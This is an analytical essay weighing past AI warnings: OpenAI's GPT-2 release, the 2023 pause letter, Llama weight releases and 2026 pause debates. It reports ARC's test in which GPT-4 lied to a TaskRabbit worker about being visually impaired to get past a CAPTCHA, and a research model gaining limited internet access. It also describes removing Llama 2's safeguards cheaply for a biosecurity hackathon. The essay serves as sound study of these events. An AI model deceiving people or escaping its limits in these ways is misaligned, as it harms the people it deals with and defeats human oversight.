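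Misleading news, the first item on OpenAI's list, is the hardest to assess. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites a study in which people judged text from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, to be accurate more often than they did disinformation written by humans. It also cites an experiment with 27,000 people in 27 countries, who found AI-generated fake news more believable and were more willing to share it. The survey concludes that AI disinformation is at least as effective as the human kind at changing beliefs. That goes somewhat further than these two results, because people can find a story believable or intend to share it without changing their minds. The survey also notes documented AI interference in several countries' 2024 elections, but that interference may have changed few votes.

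OpenAI's priorities have changed markedly since 2019, when it withheld a model partly for fear of fake news. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's decision to reclassify the risk is not evidence that the harm is small.

### Wrong about GPT-2, or wrong about the technology

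People who call the GPT-2 warning a false alarm are probably right if they mean that GPT-2 itself did little harm. OpenAI found almost no misuse before November 2019, and the main abuses of the following years came with better models. But they are wrong if they mean that fluent text generators in general have turned out harmless, since criminals use them and the four misuses on OpenAI's list fairly described what was coming.

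OpenAI's announcement can be read both ways because OpenAI described a fear about large language models as a class but withheld one model. Being right about the class does not show that withholding GPT-2 was worthwhile, and GPT-2's safety does not show that its successors would be safe. OpenAI gave no figures for the harm it expected, so no one can say whether its 2019 warning overestimated the scale of the eventual harm.

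The critics' record is mixed as well. Hugh Zhang, who thought GPT-2's samples were too poor for direct misuse, was largely right about the model, though Weiss's comments were good enough to fool trained readers. People who dismissed the whole worry as publicity were wrong about the technology. Yochai Benkler's argument that large amounts of false text would change little has held up better than either view, and the evidence on believability does not refute it.

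### Clark's retrospective

Jack Clark, who had defended the staged release as OpenAI's policy director, returned to the subject in June 2024, when he worked at Anthropic. In issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2024) wrote that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He thought the effects had also been less significant so far than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, the production of low-grade content to make money online.

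Clark gave several reasons for the misjudgement. He and his colleagues had imagined what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, when very few groups in the world had OpenAI's skills and resources. Ordinary people began to misuse AI at scale only after companies had made it very easy to use, as with ChatGPT. Solaiman and colleagues, including Clark, had warned in 2019 that a simple interface could let unskilled people do harm, though they said it was hard to predict when. They were right about the mechanism, so this part of the warning was better than Clark's later account suggests.

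Clark also faulted OpenAI for listing harms without testing them. It had run a study of fake news but no experiment to support its claim about impersonation. He suspected that withholding the model had led more people to build copies because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That is plausible for Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who wanted to show that anyone could replicate GPT-2. But his suspicion remains a guess, since nobody knows how many groups would have built similar models anyway.

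Clark's last argument was about cost. He doubled a public estimate to put the price of training GPT-2 in 2019 at $100,000, and on the same cautious basis estimated that it would cost $500 in 2024. The programmer Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at about $20. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast. This is a strong argument against trying to withhold a model permanently, but OpenAI had only hoped to gain some time.

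Clark concluded from these events that people who understand a technology can often foresee its uses but have a poor record of predicting when the harms will come, how widespread they will be and how severe. He had become wary of proposals to license AI developers, restrict open models or halt development worldwide, partly because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still supported one 2019 recommendation, that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

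Clark's essay is the most damaging criticism of the GPT-2 warning, because he had helped to make the warning and had little to gain by discrediting it. But his lesson about timing also applies to reassurances, because experts who cannot tell when a harm will arrive cannot safely say that it is a long way off. Clark seems to have recognized this, since he allowed that significant regulation might become necessary if AI kept improving as he expected.

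### OpenAI's revision and Brundage's reply

In March 2025 OpenAI explained its caution over GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental task as well as a person can, to arrive in a sudden leap. The only way to practise for that moment would be to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected AGI to come gradually. On this view, a company learns to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching how people use it, a policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

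Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes his reply that GPT-2's release had been "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each stage. He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time.

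The record from 2019 supports part of each account, but Brundage's explanation of the caution fits the evidence better than OpenAI's. OpenAI did treat GPT-2 as practice. The staff member whom Shevlane calls Cameron described the decision as partly symbolic, and in November 2019 OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule, even after others released larger models, to give the field a test case of a full staged release. But OpenAI could practise without believing in sudden leaps. Clark recalls that he and his colleagues saw in GPT-2 the successors that OpenAI could build by enlarging it step by step, which sounds much more like the gradual view.

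The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agreed that GPT-2's release had turned out to do nothing, but argued that the worries look silly only in hindsight. He said the point of releasing a model gradually is to test whether it is harmless while one can still turn it off. This was only partly possible with GPT-2, because OpenAI could hold back the larger versions if something went wrong but could not recall the weights of the smaller ones once people had downloaded them. A planned delay can also fail. Stability AI first offered access to its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own computers in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

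Brundage cared less about the history than about whether OpenAI was using it to set up a burden of proof, as he feared, under which concerns count as alarmist and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". OpenAI did not put it that way, and in the same document it recommends acting before risks have fully developed. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little.

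A rule that lets a company keep releasing models until it sees harm also depends on how well the company can detect that harm. In 2019, OpenAI was monitoring public forums, while Weiss's program was submitting a thousand comments from invented citizens to a government website.

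## The 2023 letter asking for a pause after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Fifteen days later, the public first saw an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than half of the letter consists of demands. It does not forecast that AI would soon destroy humanity, though people who call it a false alarm tend to remember it that way.

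### GPT-4 and its tests before release

GPT-4 accepted pictures as well as text, and it did well in exams written for people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored in the top 10% on a simulated American bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it got 86.4% of the questions right, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5. It did much worse on hard programming puzzles, solving 3 of 45, and it still invented facts.

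OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then tested it with more than 50 outside experts. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes the results. Weapons experts researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines, and finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours. By this rough measure, GPT-4's marginal risk was above zero. But its longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and the testers could not get it to design a new biochemical substance. Computer security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain weaknesses in short programs but was poor at writing code to exploit them.

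The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became the independent evaluator METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself, and found the model ineffective. However, ARC had only early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them, and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the released model would need further experiments.

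In a famous ARC exercise, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), drawing on ARC's fuller account, notes that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring someone, but that GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. The episode is therefore decent evidence that the model would deceive a person to finish a task, but not that it could have planned such a scheme alone.

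OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 would intensify the race between laboratories and lower their safety standards, which was partly why it had spent six months on safety work. It then consulted forecasters with good track records, who predicted that waiting another six months would also help. OpenAI released the model without waiting. Two weeks later, FLI called for a six-month pause in training stronger models, but did not object to GPT-4 staying on sale.

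### Claims, questions and demands

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The table sorts the letter's text by the kind of evidence that could count against each part.

| Part of the letter | Content | What would count against it |
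|---|---|---|
| Claims about the present | AI is becoming competitive with people at general tasks. Laboratories are in an "out-of-control race". Nobody can understand, predict or reliably control the systems, and nobody is planning adequately for them. | Facts about AI and its developers in 2023 |
| Questions about the future | Should people let machines spread propaganda, take all the jobs and eventually replace humans? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? | Nothing directly, though critics can argue that these outcomes are too unlikely to worry about |
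| Demands | A public, verifiable pause by all the main laboratories, or a government moratorium if they refuse. Shared safety rules that outside experts audit. New regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, labels for synthetic media, liability for harm and money for safety research. | Evidence that the measures would fail or cost too much |

FLI's proposed pause did not cover GPT-4. FLI said in its FAQ that it was not asking anyone to withdraw a system already on the market, and the letter proposes a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they have. But the letter opens with the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and its second paragraph begins with the claim that current systems are becoming human-competitive. A reader who combines these claims will conclude that GPT-4 was close to dangerous, which is a fair reading of the letter.

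The letter gives no date for any of the harms. Six months was the minimum length of the pause, and the only hint about timing in the letter's questions is the word "eventually". Years without those harms therefore cannot refute the warning. The urgency of the demand is easier to judge. Asking laboratories to stop immediately implies a serious chance that one of the next few models would be dangerous, but FLI never put a number on that chance.

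### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

The prediction that people often attribute to the letter comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had warned about superhuman AI for some twenty years. On 29 March, the day the letter became public, he wrote in TIME that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He refrained from signing the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, though he considered a six-month pause better than nothing.

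Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI care about people, and that one indifferent to them would use the matter they are made of for something else. He expected humans to lose any conflict with it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that nobody would survive the first failure of a superhuman AI to learn from it. He thought that making one safe could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause seemed far too short.

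Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a register of every sale of the chips that AI developers use. He said states should be willing to destroy an unauthorised data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He explained two days later that he meant states should accept the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate, and that he still opposed using nuclear weapons first.

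Yudkowsky made this prediction about superhuman AI and did not say that GPT-4 qualified, so GPT-4's harmlessness does not count against it. He gave no date for when a system would qualify. He also wrote that the important thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing, so nobody can say in advance which model would test his prediction. He may be right about this, but it means that other people cannot check his judgement before relying on it, and it is not unreasonable to distrust him on those grounds.

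### The signatories and their reasons

Fortune (2023) reported on the first day that FLI's co-founders included the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were the most famous signatories. By 31 March FLI counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. Its website now lists a total of 31,810, although counts from the spring of 2023 went above 50,000.

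Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added names to the list of signatories. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions false signatures from Yann LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, and from Xi Jinping. FLI began to verify signatures. The article also notes that the Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million. Musk's money and his place near the top of the list made it easy for critics to treat the letter as his project. He had also incorporated his own AI company, xAI, on 9 March, before the letter became public, and he launched it publicly that July.

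Most other signatories got little attention until two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked them why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 of the earliest signatories and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not envision the apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with "almost every line" of the letter, and another signatory had not read all of it.

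They had signed because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators and thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Their fears were mostly about the near future. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more numerous and more convincing. Benjamin Rosman, who studies robotics in Johannesburg, worried that criminals would clone people's voices and pretend to have kidnapped them. Fraudsters do now clone voices. Others feared mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies. James Koppel was unusual in worrying most about extinction. He argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

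WIRED covered the study in August 2023 and said in its headline that many who signed "weren't actually AI doomers". People sometimes cite the article and the study as two findings, but both rest on the same few dozen signatories, who chose to reply and may not resemble the other thirty thousand. The study does show that signing the letter was not the same as predicting doom. That is a problem for critics who treat signatures as predictions, and nearly as much of a problem for FLI. If experts will sign a text when they reject most of its lines, a long list of names is weak evidence of how many experts believe what it says.

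### Hype and present harms

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan attacked the letter on the day it appeared, in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, safety and the effect on workers were among AI's main risks, but thought the letter focused on a speculative version of each and ignored the version already hurting people.

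FLI feared a flood of propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that disinformation is easy to write but hard to spread, and that people's misplaced trust in ordinary AI output was the more pressing problem. They cited the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 personal finance articles and later found errors in 41 of them. FLI also asked about the end of all jobs and about minds that might replace humanity. On jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan described companies that built image generators from artists' work without paying for it. In response to the question about replacing humanity, they described hackers tricking AI assistants into revealing personal data, which could be done with existing models.

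Kapoor and Narayanan also accused FLI of criti-hype, a charge Jones repeated against the industry in 2026. FLI had cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 to support its claim that AI was becoming human-competitive. They objected that a test designed for humans shows little about how useful a model is in real work. This was a good criticism in March 2023, when the evidence was largely exam results and passing the bar exam did not mean that GPT-4 could practise law.

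Some of the harshest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models. All four objected in a joint statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, including labels for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms to the people and companies who deploy AI, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

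Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that not everyone had the privilege of ignoring harms that were already happening. She also said it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4". Sarah Myers West ran the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. In the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she complained that talk of hypothetical, long-term risks would distract officials from enforcing rules in the present.

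FLI answered most of these points within two days. It listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among its concerns, and said that people could work on present and future harms at the same time. It proposed measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it, which an inspector could at least check. On hype, it conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but argued that the consequences if it was right were too large to ignore.

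The complaint about distraction assumes that attention to distant risks reduces attention to present ones, but none of these critics offered a measurement of this effect. The letter itself gives some reason to doubt it, since two of its proposals, liability for harm and labels for synthetic media, would have helped the people Mitchell and her colleagues were worried about. Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed shared those worries. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who signed, thought the two camps should unite against the companies, since neither camp was getting what it wanted.

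### Objections to the pause itself

Other opponents criticized the proposed pause more than FLI's fears. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and LeCun argued against it in an online discussion in April 2023. Ng thought that only governments could stop every laboratory from building larger models, and that letting them halt a technology they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. He also thought a pause would delay benefits in education and health care. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. He thought it was too early to design safeguards for human-level AI because nobody yet knew what such a system would look like.

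BCS, the British professional body for computing, called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors, according to Fortune (2023). A blog post, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly restrain OpenAI and give other companies time to catch up, including several whose employees had signed. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that anyone could contain language models, because they were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons and people could already run a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA on a laptop.

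FLI replied that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that its request concerned only a handful of companies. The second point is a fair answer to Kapoor and Narayanan, because few organisations can afford to develop a leading model, even though copying an old one is cheap. FLI also had a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California had agreed on rules for doing them safely.

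Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, AI companies were racing one another to sell a product. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that a voluntary pause would not work, because a company that stopped alone would lose ground to competitors, perhaps to less scrupulous ones. He wanted somebody outside the companies to have the power to stop them all at once.

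FLI also weakened its case by admitting that the reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". If so, the laboratories would have resumed training before the regulators, auditors and liability rules were in place. Yudkowsky, who thought the letter asked for too little, had made much the same objection.

### The letter's claims in hindsight

No pause followed. A year later Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, wrote that the companies had if anything sped up. Neither GPT-4 nor the more powerful models that came after it caused a catastrophe. On the evidence so far, the risk from the next few models was smaller than the word "immediately" suggested, and a six-month halt in 2023 would not have prevented any known disaster. It would have had drawbacks, because people were finding these systems useful.

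FLI's claims about the present have held up better. Its claim that laboratories were in a race was hardly controversial even then. Bender, who rejected almost everything else in the letter, accepted it in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, and OpenAI had already named racing as a risk.

FLI exaggerated when it wrote that nobody could predict the systems. OpenAI had used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast GPT-4's final error rate at predicting text. It had also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems almost as well. But OpenAI reported that certain abilities remained hard to predict, and those are the abilities that matter to someone worried about an unpleasant surprise.

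In 2023, the claim that AI was becoming human-competitive looked like hype to many specialists. It no longer does, now that AI companies rely on their own models for a good part of their research.

The four questions are harder to judge. The record since GPT-2 shows that people use AI for fraud and fakery on a large scale, but there is still little evidence that machine-written propaganda has changed many minds. AI has not taken all the jobs. Nobody has built minds that outnumber and replace humans, and humans control civilisation about as much as they did before. FLI asked about these last outcomes as things that might eventually happen, so the questions are still open in 2026.

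Defenders of the letter usually point to its influence. Häggström told Analytics India Magazine that he and the other signatories had "put the safety issue and the risk issue on the public agenda", and that they had proposed the pause to make the discussion concrete. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford who also signed, saw politicians debating harms they would not have discussed before. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, reported that many heads of AI companies who had not signed the letter signed a one-sentence statement on extinction that May.

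Signatories who say they only wanted a conversation could be making excuses after their demand failed. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews are some evidence against this, since signatories told them the same thing in April and May 2023. But the letter was already worldwide news by then, and the interviewees may have adjusted their memories to fit.

The letter's effect on policy is also difficult to separate from that of other events. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the letter, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. ChatGPT would have drawn politicians' attention to AI without FLI's help. There is better evidence for smaller effects. According to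 FLI, UNESCO used the letter to press its member states to adopt its ethical principles for AI more quickly. Aguirre wrote that companies still built the most powerful systems with little meaningful oversight, and did not present any of these developments as a victory.

### Pauses and acceleration in 2026

Anthropic revived the idea of a pause on 4 June 2026 in *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with less and less human involvement. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic thought this could happen within two years. FLI's letter gave no such time frame, but Anthropic's did, so by mid-2028 there will be some evidence of how good its warning was.

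Headlines again went further than the text. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) is typical. Anthropic had written that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, and that the world should have the option of a pause. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported that the company did not offer to stop by itself, because rivals would race ahead. Hendrycks had made the same point three years earlier, and now one of the competing companies was making it. In 2024, Jack Clark, one of the report's two authors, had been wary of proposals for a worldwide halt, so his support for even the option of a pause is a noticeable change.

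Fudan University also noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing a few days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing may lead people to suspect that the warning was advertising, but it is not evidence of whether self-improving AI is two years away.

Three days after Anthropic's report, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) accused FLI of crying wolf with its letter. It said FLI had wanted a pause before runaway AI destroyed humanity, and three years later "humans are still around". It added that most people who predicted doom had retreated to claiming that AI would eliminate all jobs, while American unemployment was only 4.3%.

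This misreads the letter. FLI had not said that humanity would be gone by 2026, and nobody had to retreat to the question about jobs, because it was in the original text. Warnings of extinction also continued. Jacob Coxon gave one three months later, when he left Anthropic. The unemployment figure is better evidence, but only against people who predicted mass unemployment by now.

The Internet Governance Project is more persuasive on whether a pause could work. Every major government and company would have to take part, and each would gain by cheating. Governments would not want foreign inspectors looking at their most advanced software and hardware. Even if inspectors caught a large country breaking the agreement, nobody could force it to stop. A system strict enough to succeed would require worldwide surveillance of computing. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and promised research on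 how to verify a pause. The Internet Governance Project replied that the difficulty is getting rival states to commit, which research will not solve. Events have so far supported the Project's view. The Trump administration found Anthropic's proposal unacceptable, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), although it had become more anxious about AI. Two days before Anthropic's report, the administration had set up a voluntary scheme that let federal agencies examine powerful models for up to 30 days before developers shared them more widely.

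OpenAI then paused twice without any treaty. According to Axios, on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and an algorithm rewards its successes. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it took a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models with no live internet connection, and has a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

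These pauses disprove the strongest version of the objection to FLI's letter, that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop at all. They give little support to the proposal itself, because together they lasted less than a month, no competitor had to join in, and OpenAI resumed on its own terms. Aguirre had complained in 2024 that even careful companies would experiment until their systems became manifestly dangerous and only then think about pausing. The incident behind OpenAI's second pause was minor, and the company did stop, but only after something had gone wrong. The incident also gives some support to FLI's old claim that developers could not reliably control what they were building.

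METR, the successor to the team that had tested GPT-4 for ARC, supplied the most direct evidence on speed. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. This is still far from a system that improves itself without people, so the estimate does not refute the Internet Governance Project, which doubts that self-improvement will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. But it does make Anthropic's concern in June look less like a repeat of the 2023 scare.

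FLI had wanted independent experts to audit the laboratories. METR's assessment is close to that, except that Anthropic took part voluntarily and controlled what the public could read. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

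## Warnings about Meta's Llama models, 2023 to 2024

Unlike the pause letter, which was about what AI companies should build, the warnings to Meta were about giving models away. In February 2023 Meta offered a language model to selected researchers, and by July 2024 it was publishing much larger ones for anyone to download. Some critics thought Meta's latest release was dangerous, and others feared what would happen if it released stronger models the same way. Several made both claims at once, which makes their warnings harder to judge now.

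### The leak of the first LLaMA

The largest version of the first LLaMA had 65 billion parameters. Meta sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. This restriction lasted only days. Somebody posted the full model on the forum 4chan and on BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files between users' computers, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

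On 6 June two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They thought Meta should have foreseen the leak, and complained that it had published far less about its safety testing than OpenAI had for GPT-4. They named mostly familiar harms, such as spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They reported that LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretended to be a person's son and asked for money, which ChatGPT refused to write.

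The senators could cite little misuse of LLaMA. People had used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built on it, after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting LLaMA, which would "always be available to bad actors". They acknowledged that criminals had misused ChatGPT, a closed system, and that open models stop a few companies from dominating the field and let outsiders find flaws.

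The senators ended their letter with nine questions about how Meta assessed such risks and whether it had considered safer ways of giving researchers access. They did not ask for a ban, although experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI. It would be hard to call the letter a false alarm, because the senators named crimes that were already common, gave no date and asked mainly for information.

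### "A template to build a nuclear bomb"

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use, as Confino reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (2023). Its largest version had 70 billion parameters. This time, Meta did not restrict the weights to researchers.

The most quoted warning came within a day from Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who had co-chaired a British government review of AI. She told the BBC that she worried about how to regulate open models and whether the industry could regulate itself, adding, "It's a bit like giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb." MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's report with the whole remark. Two months later, The Guardian (2023) repeated the comparison without her point about regulation, so it read as a claim about what Llama 2 could do.

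Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called the comparison "complete hyperbole", according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023). He said the models were "quite stupid" in many ways, that 350 people had spent several months testing them for problems, and that other developers were releasing open models all the time. He said in Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) that tests on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had found only "very marginal" issues. He also told the BBC, as quoted by Fortune (2023), that many warnings of existential threats concerned models that did not yet exist.

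This is a good answer to anyone who thought Llama 2 could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't address worries about later models, some of which Meta meant to build. Clegg had written a week earlier that safety sometimes required a closed model, so he and Meta's critics agreed that some models should not be open. They disagreed about how close such models were and whether Meta should decide which ones to keep closed. Max Tegmark, who had organised the pause letter, told The Guardian that September that "dangerous technology should not be open source". Clegg could have agreed with that statement, because it doesn't specify which models are dangerous.

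### The protest at Meta's office

Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. In her announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023), she called Meta's most advanced models "fundamentally unsafe" and demanded that the company stop releasing weights before it published more capable ones. In a press notice, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), she asked for AI to be regulated like medicines or aircraft, which companies must show are safe before selling them.

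The same notice quotes Peter Park, an MIT researcher, as saying that people were already using openly released models to make non-consensual pornography and hateful material. He expected "Llama 2 and successors" to make fraud and propaganda campaigns much easier. Because his forecast included future models, evidence about Llama 2 alone can't refute it. According to the IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, the protest went ahead, and defenders of Meta's policy replied that only an open approach could make AI trustworthy.

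Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared Elmore's worries. In a comment under her announcement, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the current models were far less dangerous than the ones most safety advocates feared. He expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm, and wanted the protesters to say clearly that they opposed the policy because of what future models might do. Otherwise, he wrote, they would look like "miscalibrated alarmists", and in five or ten years any proposal to reduce the risk of extinction would carry the "baggage" of false claims about earlier models. Ngo described the crying-wolf accusation earlier than most of the people who now make it. Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that later ones would be less safe still.

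Tyler Johnston, who had worked on animal-welfare campaigns, doubted that the distinction mattered at a protest, because most of the public would hear either message as "Meta's AI is bad". He thought precision mattered more when drafting laws. He may have been right about passers-by, but opponents also read slogans and can quote them years later.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, planned to attend even though he did not think the Llama models were dangerous yet. He feared that if Meta kept publishing weights, terrorists would eventually use them. As with the pause letter, some people supported a text more alarming than their own view.

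### The argument against releasing weights

The critics' main argument starts from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. A company that wrongly withholds a harmless model can still publish it a month later, but it cannot undo the release of a harmful one. This argument does not depend on how capable Llama 2 was.

Critics also argued that anyone who has a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reported that removing Llama 2's safeguards cost about $200, whereas training the model had cost millions. The protesters noted that Meta had also released a base version with no safety training at all. A company that tests only the version with safeguards therefore learns little about what a determined criminal could do with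 the weights.

After a skilled person has altered a model once, unskilled people can download the result. Kapoor and colleagues describe this happening with image generators. Once somebody had adapted one to make sexual images of a particular person, people with no expertise could produce them far more easily than with Photoshop. Useful changes spread in the same way, including better defences and versions for languages that large companies neglect.

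These points are sound, but they do not show that any particular model is dangerous. If a model cannot help anyone do serious harm even without its safeguards, its permanence matters little. The critics also needed evidence of what the models could do, and for the worst harms they looked for it mainly in biology.

### A hackathon on pandemic agents

In 2023 Gopal and colleagues, biosecurity researchers based mostly at MIT and SecureBio, recruited 17 people around Boston for an experiment. Some knew no biology and others were graduate students in synthetic biology. Each had one to three hours to find out how a terrorist might obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it probably would not spread.

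The participants put their questions to two versions of Llama 2 side by side, Meta's version with its safeguards and another with the safeguards removed. The researchers asked participants to be completely open about their pretended intentions. The researchers reasoned that even an imperfectly protected model should refuse such blatant requests, so Meta's version could stand in for a future model with excellent safeguards.

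Eleven of the 17 followed this instruction throughout. Meta's version almost always refused to help them, while the altered version nearly always tried. All but one participant reported that the altered version was much more useful. The researchers compared the conversations with a private list of the information a terrorist would need. No participant had found all of it, though one came very close. The model also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

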